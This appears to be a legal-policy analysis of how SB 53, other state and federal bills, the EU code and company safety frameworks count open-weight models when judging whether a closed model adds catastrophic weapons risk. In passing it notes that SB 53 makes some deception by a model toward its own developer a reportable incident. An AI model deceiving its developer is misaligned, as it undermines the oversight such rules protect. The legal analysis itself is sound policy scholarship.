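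In a lawsuit, the claimant has the burden of proving that causation is more likely than not, so doubt about what the attacker would otherwise have done favors the developer. A risk assessment has no claimant, so the developer has to estimate for itself whether people who would misuse its model would find the open one, get it running and succeed with it.

A company has a weaker claim when the other model the attacker could have used is its own earlier release. Under the restatement's but-for rule, a court considers whether the harm would have occurred "even if the actor had not been negligent", so it could compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had released neither model. The company could reasonably answer that nobody can recall the old weights and that only the new release is under assessment, but if the old model is also a frontier model, the company still has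 to assess its risk.

### The two numbers in an invented example

Tort law usually deals with a single past injury, while SB 53 covers harm that may never happen. Nobody knows which model a future attacker will use, so the developer has to estimate probabilities.

California's asbestos cases offer the nearest precedent. A worker with cancer may have breathed fibers from many companies' products, and doctors can't tell whose fibers started the disease. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California held that a plaintiff need only show that exposure to a defendant's product was a substantial factor in causing or contributing to the *risk* of cancer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* states this standard for juries. The standard suits a statute about risk, but it still requires exposure. Asbestos that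 the worker was never exposed to added nothing to the risk, which suggests counting the models that attackers are likely to use.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Over some period, the probability of a catastrophic attack is 3.0% if only an open-weight model is available, and 3.2% if a closed model is available as well. If an attack happens with both available, there is an 80% chance that the attacker uses the closed model. Two different figures follow:

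increase in risk = 3.2% − 3.0% = 0.2 percentage points

risk of an attack that uses the closed model = 80% × 3.2% = 2.56 percentage points

The smaller figure is how much the probability of an attack would fall if the closed model disappeared. The larger one is the probability that the closed model will help with an attack, including attacks that the open model would have made possible anyway.

| Reading of "materially contribute" | What the developer counts | Result |
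|---|---|---|
| But-for | Only attacks that would not happen without the closed model | 0.2 points |
| Actual contribution | Every attack in which the closed model gives more than trivial help | 2.56 points |
| California tort rule, applied strictly | But-for attacks, plus attacks that use both models when either would be enough | Between the two |

Applying the strict tort rule also requires knowing how much of the 2.56 points came from attackers who use both models when either alone would be enough. If it were half, the rule would count those 1.28 points plus the 0.2 points of extra attacks, or 1.48 in total.

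The gap between the readings is large. The closed model would be involved in four out of five attacks, but if it prevents no attacks, only about 8% of the attacks that use it (0.2 out of 2.56) depend on it. A claimant with only these figures could not show that a particular attack probably depended on the closed model.

The other requirement, that the risk be "material", concerns whether the chosen figure is big enough to matter, not which figure to choose. Even the smallest figure, 0.2 points, might be big enough. It represents a 1-in-500 chance of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a company would struggle to call that immaterial. Under the but-for reading, the closed model's contribution is therefore immaterial only when the open model brings the increase close to zero. If the probability were 3.2% with or without the closed model, the but-for figure would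 be zero and the actual-contribution figure would still be 2.56 points.

### Whether this route empties the exclusion

The main objection to the but-for reading comes from the structure of the definition. The Legislature wrote that a foundation model can't serve as the public source. If a developer could still cite that model to show that its own contribution was immaterial, much the same evidence that failed under the exclusion would succeed under the main definition, and the words "other than a foundation model" would have very little effect.

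The developer can reply that materiality is a separate requirement. Suppose a park bans vehicles that cause a material nuisance but exempts bicycles, other than electric ones. An electric bicycle isn't automatically exempt, but the park still has to show that it causes a material nuisance. Likewise, a risk outside SB 53's exclusion still has to meet every part of the definition. The limit on sources would also keep some effect, because the exclusion only requires comparing a model's output with a public source, while the causation argument requires evidence about what attackers would do.

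This reply is sound, but it doesn't address a wider problem with the but-for reading. If a contribution were immaterial whenever the same help was available elsewhere, the Legislature would have had little need to exclude information from books and websites. The exclusion makes more sense if the drafters assumed that a model can materially contribute to harm even when the same information is available elsewhere.

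The objection is weaker because the drafters did not avoid redundancy. The definition's third exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This would apply, for example, if an attacker's own program did the damage and a frontier model only edited the program's on-screen text. But the main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion seems to remove almost nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't mention it among its examples of the late exemptions that narrowed the bill.

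An open-weight model is arguably "other software" too, so a developer might try to use this exclusion when an attacker combined an open-weight model with the developer's own. That would do little to help the developer, because the exclusion still depends on whether its own model materially contributed. The wording implies that a model can be part of what causes a harm without contributing materially, which suggests that "materially" refers to how much the model contributed. That fits the actual-contribution reading better than the but-for one.

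Another part of the act also suggests that a model can contribute materially without increasing the risk. SB 53 treats some deception by a model as a reportable incident if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the drafters wrote "contribute" in the main definition. In *Ethan C.*, the Supreme Court of California inferred that when a statute includes language in one place and omits it in another on a similar subject, the omission is probably deliberate. The inference is modest here because the incident clause deals with a model's behavior toward its own developer.

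On balance, the actual-contribution reading fits SB 53 better, although a court that followed *Viner* closely could reasonably prefer the but-for test when the open model was available but unused. Even under that test, the tester's results in the opening example would show only that a substitute exists. The developer would still need to show that attackers would turn to it and do as much harm with it.

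## How other state laws, federal bills and the EU draw the line

Other lawmakers have copied much of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois kept the words about foundation models. A federal draft of June 2026 omitted them, and the bill that followed in July restored them beside a phrase that seems to contradict them. If Congress passes that bill, its definition could displace California's.

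### Illinois and New York

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, shortly before the federal draft appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, follows California's SB 53 almost word for word. It keeps the phrase "expert-level assistance" and the requirement that public information be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so under this text an open-weight model's answers don't count as public in Illinois either.

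The Illinois text treats open releases differently in one respect. A company that trained a frontier model is not the "frontier developer" of a version modified by an unaffiliated person. Trade groups asked California for a similar provision and didn't get it. The provision limits the original company's responsibility, but it doesn't make the modified model's outputs publicly accessible information, because the modified model is still a foundation model.

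Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year starting January 1, 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks and risk assessments, so it may have to decide whether the developer was right to leave a risk out.

New York's RAISE Act initially had no exclusion for public information. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm" rather than catastrophic risk. It covered harm to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, that a developer's frontier model "caused or materially enabled". If a human attacker did the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, the phrase California courts use in tort cases. A developer that wanted to cite an open-weight model would therefore have had to argue about causation.

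New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended definition probably includes California's exclusion, but a developer should check the enacted wording, because omitting one phrase would change whether open-weight model outputs count as publicly accessible information.

### A European code and an American export rule

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. It lets a developer compare its model with another model that is safe. If the developer can show that its own model is "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk, some duties become lighter. For example, the developer may not need outside evaluators for that risk.

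The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out or have gone through a full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. An open-weight model can meet these conditions, and its published weights make it easier to study than a rival's closed model. But a model that gives dangerous help with weapons can't serve as a reference, even if many people have downloaded it.

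The US Commerce Department's January 2025 export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, drew the line by availability instead. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It did not restrict published weights, and it reportedly exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed more closed models from control. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements applied, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

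Availability is a sensible test for an export control, which is meant to keep something from foreign buyers. A license requirement achieves little if the buyer can download a better model for free. But SB 53 is mainly about disclosure, and the state may want to know what a model can do even if another model can do the same.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4, 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its weapons provision covers a frontier model that provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN weapon (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft has no separate exclusion for public information. It excludes only risk from lawful federal government activity.

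The drafters thus replaced a test of how good the help is with a test of whether the public can get it. The draft's definition would cover amateurish help that nobody else offers, which California's would not. At least on the plain meaning of the words, expert help that an open-weight model also gives would fall inside California's definition but outside the draft's, because anyone can download the model and get its help.

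The word "assistance" makes this easier to argue than it would be in California. A file of weights may not be readable information, but a person who runs the model gets assistance, including answers to follow-up questions. Few people own the hardware needed to run the largest open-weight models, but people can rent it, and companies host many of these models for a fee.

Read literally, though, the phrase covers too much. The developer of a closed model that anyone can subscribe to could argue that the model's help is publicly available too. The weapons branch would then apply only to models that the public can't use yet. A developer could also take a model out of the weapons branch by publishing its weights. Congress is unlikely to want that, so a court would probably read the phrase as if it included the word "otherwise", as California's exclusion does.

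Even with "otherwise" added, two companies selling equally dangerous closed models could each cite the other's model to show that the help its own model gives is otherwise available to the public. Neither model would then meet the weapons branch. A court could avoid this by ignoring all foundation models when deciding what is available, but the June draft's definition contains no such instruction.

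The draft also gave developers a better causation argument. It dropped "materially contribute" and covered deaths, injuries and damage "as a result of" what a frontier model does. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that "results from" in a federal drug law requires but-for causation, at least when the drug alone would not have been enough to kill. If a court read the draft the same way, a developer could argue that an attacker would have done the same harm with an open-weight model.

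### Two tests in the FRONTIER Act

Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. The safety provisions went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much closer to California's. It again requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm and that the harm arise from a single incident. It also includes California's exclusion for publicly available information, which likewise counts only sources other than a foundation model.

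But the weapons branch, which now includes cyber weapons as well as CBRN weapons, still covers only "assistance that is not publicly available". A textbook counts as public under both this phrase and the exclusion, while an open-weight model seems to count only under the phrase.

Suppose a museum has this rule: "Visitors may not bring in drinks that are not sold in the building. This ban does not cover a drink sold in a similar form anywhere in the building other than from a vending machine." A visitor arrives with a lemonade that is sold only from the lobby's vending machine. The first sentence doesn't seem to ban the lemonade, because it is sold in the building. The exception in the second sentence doesn't apply, because the lemonade is sold only from a vending machine. Can the visitor bring it in?

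The visitor's reasoning is valid. An exception only removes things from a ban, so a drink that was never banned stays allowed even if it doesn't qualify for the exception. Similarly, a developer can argue that help matched by an open-weight model is publicly available and so never meets the weapons branch, whether or not the exclusion applies.

The better argument against the developer is that the words "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect if help from open-weight models already fell outside the weapons branch, because the exclusion matters mostly for that branch.

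American courts apply the rule that a specific provision governs a general one. In *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), bankruptcy law gave debtors several ways to get a plan approved over a lender's objection. One set detailed conditions for selling the lender's collateral, and another was general. The Supreme Court held that debtors couldn't use the general one to make a sale that broke the detailed conditions. The FRONTIER Act likewise gives a developer two ways to treat help as public, and only the exclusion specifies which sources count. On this reading, a developer can't use the general phrase to get around the limit on sources.

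A developer could distinguish *RadLAX*, since the phrase in the weapons branch is part of what makes a risk catastrophic in the first place. Redundancy is also weaker evidence than usual in this bill, because the phrase and the exclusion overlap on either reading. If a textbook contains the same help, both remove the risk. The drafting also shows signs of haste. The bill numbers its definitions, but several cross-references cite them by letter, as if they came from an earlier version. The overlap may be left over from combining the June draft with California's text.

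The drafting history supports the limit on sources. The June text had only the general phrase, and a month later the sponsors added an exclusion that mentions foundation models. Courts usually assume that a change in wording is meant to change something, although a discussion draft is weaker evidence than an enacted law. The sponsors' explanation doesn't help much. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* for the July bill describes the assistance as "not otherwise publicly available", which adds the missing "otherwise", but then says that the definition excludes "publicly accessible information" without mentioning the limit on sources.

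A court could also try to distinguish "assistance" from "information". Interactive help from an open-weight model would then count as public under the weapons branch, but facts from the same model would not under the exclusion. Although this gives both words a meaning, the result is backwards because a developer could cite an open-weight model for interactive troubleshooting, the most worrying kind of help, but not for a list of facts.

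### Emergency orders

In California, leaving a risk out mainly affects what a developer must assess and disclose. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

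Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that gives new and serious help with a biological weapon, and thousands of people download it. The Secretary then orders a second company to suspend a closed model that gives the same help. If open-weight help counts as publicly available, the second company could argue that its model no longer presents a catastrophic risk of this kind. The bill requires the Secretary to rescind an order once the restricted activity would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. One irreversible release would therefore weaken the government's power over every other model with the same capability.

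It would be odd for Congress to create an emergency power that stops working in this way. The second company could reply that suspending its model would prevent little harm when the open model is already widely available. That may be true, but the Secretary could consider it when deciding whether an order is worthwhile, a choice the Secretary would not have if the help fell outside the definition.

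The criminal penalties, by contrast, are a reason to read the bill in a company's favor, since courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favor of the defendant. But the crime is willfully violating an order, and the bill doesn't let anyone contest the validity of a final order in an enforcement case. A company that disagreed with the Secretary's reading would have to challenge the order itself.

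The definition also affects audits. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organization. The organization would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the definition excludes help that an open-weight model also gives, the organization would count less risk and the developer would pass more easily.

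The limit on sources probably governs, so help from an open-weight model would not count as public under the FRONTIER Act. This is much less certain than in California, where the law has no competing phrase. Congress could settle the question by deleting "that is not publicly available" from the weapons branch.

| Text | Wording | Does open-weight help count as public? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public "from a source other than a foundation model" | No |
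| Illinois SB 315, May 2026 amendment | Same as California | No |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model, with no public-information exclusion | Not addressed, so it matters only for causation |
| New York RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Closer to California's, probably with the same exclusion | Probably not |
| Great American AI Act draft | "assistance that is not publicly available" | Yes, on the plain wording |
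| FRONTIER Act as introduced | The June phrase plus California's exclusion | Disputed, but probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Comparison with a "similarly safe or safer" model | Availability doesn't matter; the open-weight model must itself be safe |
| US export rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Reportedly left out closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Yes, in effect |

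### What would happen to California's rule

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It isn't clear whether duties already in force count as "new", but according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal law, so California's attorney general might apply the federal definition instead of the state's.

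The bill describes the three areas largely in terms of catastrophic risk. If help from open-weight models counts as public, matching help from a closed model creates no catastrophic risk under federal law, and California could argue that Section 9 leaves it free to require disclosures about that help. The reading that gives developers the lightest federal duties would therefore leave states the most room to regulate. California's argument may not succeed in practice, because Section 9 also covers disclosures about a model's capabilities that relate to assessing catastrophic risks, and a developer's report will usually discuss catastrophic and other risks together.

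On November 19, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that turns the clause into "floor preemption", meaning that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by November 29. Weaker state laws would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

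Whether SB 53 is more protective than the federal law on open-weight models depends on how a court reads the federal definition. Suppose a closed model gives the same help with a biological weapon as an open-weight model. If the federal law treats that help as public, the developer could leave it out of its federal assessment but would still have to consider it under SB 53, so California's rule would be more protective. If the limit on sources also applies to the federal definition, the two laws treat the help alike and California's exclusion adds no protection.

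SB 53 is narrower than the FRONTIER Act elsewhere. It covers help with a CBRN weapon only if the help is expert-level, a condition the federal bill lacks. The federal bill also covers help with a cyber weapon, whereas SB 53's cyber provision concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If officials compared the laws as a whole, SB 53 would probably count as weaker, since it doesn't provide for emergency orders or itself require outside audits. A duty-by-duty comparison might let California keep its duty to assess help that open-weight models also give.

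A transparency law protects people by making companies disclose information, though a developer could object that extra paperwork about help anyone can get protects nobody. The new text could avoid this dispute by specifying how to compare the laws and who decides.

Under Illinois's SB 315, the state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's. The federal law's incident-reporting and audit requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and its approach to catastrophic risk must be substantially equivalent. If the federal definition of catastrophic risk left out help available from open-weight models, the agency would have a reason to refuse the designation.

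The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from September, lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23. Saxena reported that Obernolte, speaking that month, said he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by the end of November Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

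If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the dispute over state laws was still open on December 1, when Utah legislator Doug Fiefia debated it with a technology trade group and a privacy group. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, but Section 9 of the bill as introduced has no end date.

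## The baselines developers set in their own safety frameworks

SB 53 also lets developers account for open-weight models in their own safety frameworks. Section 22757.12(a)(2) of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Legislature set no thresholds itself, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

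The baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of test tasks with the tools of 2021, 35% with an open-weight model that anyone can download today, and 40% with a company's new closed model. The company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model with an uplift of at least 20 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

uplift over the tools of 2021 = 40% − 10% = 30 points

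uplift over the open-weight model = 40% − 35% = 5 points

The company must add safeguards if its framework uses the first baseline but not if it uses the second. The choice also affects what the public learns, because a large developer's transparency report has to summarize only the risk assessments its framework calls for. A company could therefore use its framework to get much of what the public-information exclusion denies it.

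Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them and traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

### OpenAI and the tools of 2021

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which TensorFeed dates to May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2*, dated April 15, 2025, sets out the company's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires.

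The governance framework has three CBRN tiers. Tier 1 covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or only a minor uplift to experts. Tier 2 covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Tier 3 covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

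The baseline for Tier 2 is "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". So OpenAI still measures against 2021 in the document that California can enforce. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline includes no chatbots of the current kind. Some language models existed in 2021, including small open-weight ones, and SB 53 would not count those as public sources if they were foundation models. They were too weak for this difference between OpenAI's baseline and the law's to matter much.

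A closed model that gives a novice far more help than the tools of 2021 did belongs in Tier 2, even if an open-weight model gives the same answers. A developer's lawyer might argue for Tier 1, since that tier doesn't limit the sources of "publicly available information" and the closed model offers minimal advantage over the open-weight model's answers if those answers count. But it would make little sense for a model that meets the description of a higher tier to stay in the lower one. The examples for Tier 2 also compare the model with the open internet and manuals, and they mention successful troubleshooting.

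Other models can still influence the decision on a threshold, because OpenAI's risk assessments draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models", and the final decision is a "holistic judgment". A reviewer could give some weight to an open-weight release in making that judgment. The framework also provides for caution, since OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

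### Anthropic's move to the models of 2023

The first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, compared the risk of misuse with a baseline without language models. Anthropic has tested its models in a similar way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use a version of Anthropic's Claude without safeguards. The institute lists no such trial for the six other companies it covered.

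The policy has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use such weapons, but it states no baseline. A reader could take that to mean help compared with no AI at all, as in the trial, but the wording also allows a comparison with other models.

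The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of having "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Anthropic therefore no longer limits the baseline to non-AI sources, at least for new weapons, but it fixes the baseline at 2023, so an open-weight model released in 2026 doesn't raise it.

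The 2023 baseline fits SB 53 less well than OpenAI's 2021 baseline does. GPT-4 and open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 were available in 2023, and SB 53's exclusion would not count help from any of them. The mismatch may be small in practice for this threshold, because the chatbots of 2023 could not substitute for a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic's framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published before the act took effect. It is separate from the older Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic said would remain voluntary. An index of company policies on Longterm Wiki lists a March 2026 edition of the compliance framework. That framework has its own tiers, which determine Anthropic's obligations to California and may use a different baseline from the 2023 one.

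### Meta's two comparisons

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* replaced its earlier Frontier AI Framework. Meta announced the new framework on April 8, 2026, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*.

Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than tiers of model capability. An outcome is in scope only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about in the same way with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". This is close to SB 53's test. New laboratory equipment or a new textbook could raise Meta's baseline, but an open-weight language model could not. The chemical and biological outcomes include small groups with low or moderate skills becoming able to complete complex scientific work.

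Meta rates a model high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one of the company's threat scenarios. It rates a model critical if continued development could substantially contribute to one, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

Meta's framework does not define "uniquely", so it is unclear whether Meta counts other available models when it decides what a model uniquely enables. On the word's ordinary meaning, an open-weight rival would count, because a model does not uniquely enable something that a freely downloadable model also enables. Meta could instead read the word together with the "net new" test and compare its model only with a world without general-purpose AI. That reading makes the framework more consistent but is further from how people use the word.

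Either way, the effect on deployment is limited. Even if an open-weight rival kept Meta's model below the critical level, the model would still be high risk if it could substantially contribute to the scenario. Meta could then deploy it only after mitigations had reduced its risk to a "moderate or lower" level. The classification matters more for continued development, which Meta restricts only at the critical level.

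Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and other companies. It tests these models and publishes the results to give "comparative context". Open-weight models are easy to include because Meta can run them itself. The comparison helps show which risks to expect from a new model, but nothing in the definition of high risk lets Meta subtract the help that the reference models give from the help that its own model gives.

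The previous edition of Meta's framework covered forthcoming Meta models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models. A stronger release by another company could therefore have put a Meta model outside the entire framework, even if the Meta model's own capabilities had not changed.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to September 22, 2025, and xAI's Risk Management Framework to August 20, 2025. Both companies may have newer versions. In July 2026, the institute reported that all five companies discussed here had been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

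Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework says a model reaches its CBRN threshold when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Additional harm has to be measured against a baseline, but the threshold doesn't specify a date or set of tools for one. Google could use a world without AI as the baseline, or one that already contains capable open-weight models.

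xAI's 2025 edition relies on a different kind of measure. xAI tests how often its system answers questions that it is supposed to refuse, including questions about biological and chemical weapons, and aims for fewer than 1 in 20. A refusal rate needs no baseline. If the system answers too many restricted questions, it fails the test even if an open-weight model would answer all of them. But the test doesn't measure how much a successful answer would help anyone, so it can't show whether a model adds a lot of risk or very little.

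### When a competitor releases a model without safeguards

A baseline determines whether a model counts as dangerous. A competitor clause then lets a company relax its safeguards if another company has released a comparable model without them.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It could relax its safeguards only if it concluded that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledged doing so publicly, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

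An open-weight release meets some of these conditions almost automatically. People who download a model can remove most of its safeguards, so a capable open-weight model will usually lack protections comparable to those of a closed service. For the same reason, nearly any filter that OpenAI runs on its own servers would be "more protective". The condition about overall risk would therefore be the main constraint, and OpenAI itself would judge whether its release met it.

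The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the change to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly, and noted earlier accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards for speed. OpenAI answered with the list of conditions, in particular the promise to remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's governance framework for SB 53 has no competitor clause.

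Anthropic's policy originally contained a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level. Even before the rewrite, though, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. In that case, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

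The policy rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24 made this reasoning central. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It cited a collective-action problem: if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

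Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", which Version 3.4 defines as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Open-weight models fit that description better than closed ones because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

The policy sets conditions on this argument. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies on a marginal analysis, its published risk report must compare its models and mitigations with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its judgment. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to raise awareness of the risks and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must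 approve the report. Anthropic must still assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters on dangerous requests. This is one of the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. A new open-weight model would therefore give Anthropic no reason under the policy to drop these filters, though the company could amend the policy.

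An appendix already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also contains commitments that depend on competitors, but these can make Anthropic stricter. For example, if Anthropic clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses that lead. "Highly capable" means that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology doesn't trigger the commitment.

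The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the February rewrite. It also found that the five companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. Anthropic has not restored the old promise, but in April 2026 it clarified that it may consider pausing even when none of the commitments in the appendix applies.

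| Developer and edition | Baseline for CBRN help | Fixed or moving | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed | None, though the voluntary Preparedness Framework has one |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026, voluntary) | Best AI models of 2023 for new weapons; unstated for known weapons | Fixed for new weapons; unclear for known ones | Yes, through marginal risk analysis |
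| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Unstated, but the harm must be "additional" | Unclear | Presents some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2 (April 2026) | Existing tools without general-purpose AI; "uniquely enable" may include other models | For scope, moves with non-AI tools but not with new AI models; for "uniquely enable", arguably moves with new AI models too | None apparent |
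| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None, because xAI measures refusals | Neither | None apparent |

### Whether a framework may count open-weight models

None of these frameworks clearly uses current open-weight models as the baseline for measuring CBRN help. Suppose a company wrote one that did, with a threshold covering only models that give novices much more help than the best open-weight model available on the day of the test. Would that framework comply with SB 53?

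SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" for the whole chapter, so a developer's safety framework can't add an exclusion that the Legislature left out. But the developer could argue that it has only set a threshold, and that section 22757.12(a)(2) refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". The act requires the developer to describe its approach but sets no minimum quality for it. On this view, a poor threshold is lawful as long as the developer publishes and follows it.

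The opposing argument relies on the rest of the same sentence, which requires that the thresholds be used to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". That phrase brings in the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, including its limit on public sources. A threshold that ignores any danger also posed by an open-weight model will miss some risks that the definition covers. If it is the company's only threshold, the company has arguably not described how it identifies catastrophic risk at all.

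I think the first argument wins in most cases, because the Legislature chose not to tell companies how to assess risk. The second argument becomes strong when a framework has no other way to detect the risks that its baseline removes. The company could weaken the second argument by relying on the but-for reading of "materially contribute", which would bring an open-weight baseline closer to the statutory definition. However, comparing test scores wouldn't show what attackers would do.

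A company that wants to take open-weight models into account would be safer measuring its own model against a fixed baseline, reporting the result, and then explaining that it chose lighter safeguards because a downloadable model already gives the same help. SB 53 requires the framework to cover both assessing a risk and responding to it, but treats them as separate subjects. It doesn't prohibit choosing lighter safeguards for this reason, and the public would still learn what the model can do. The competitor clause in OpenAI's voluntary framework works in roughly this way, since the model's danger level stays the same and only the safeguards change.

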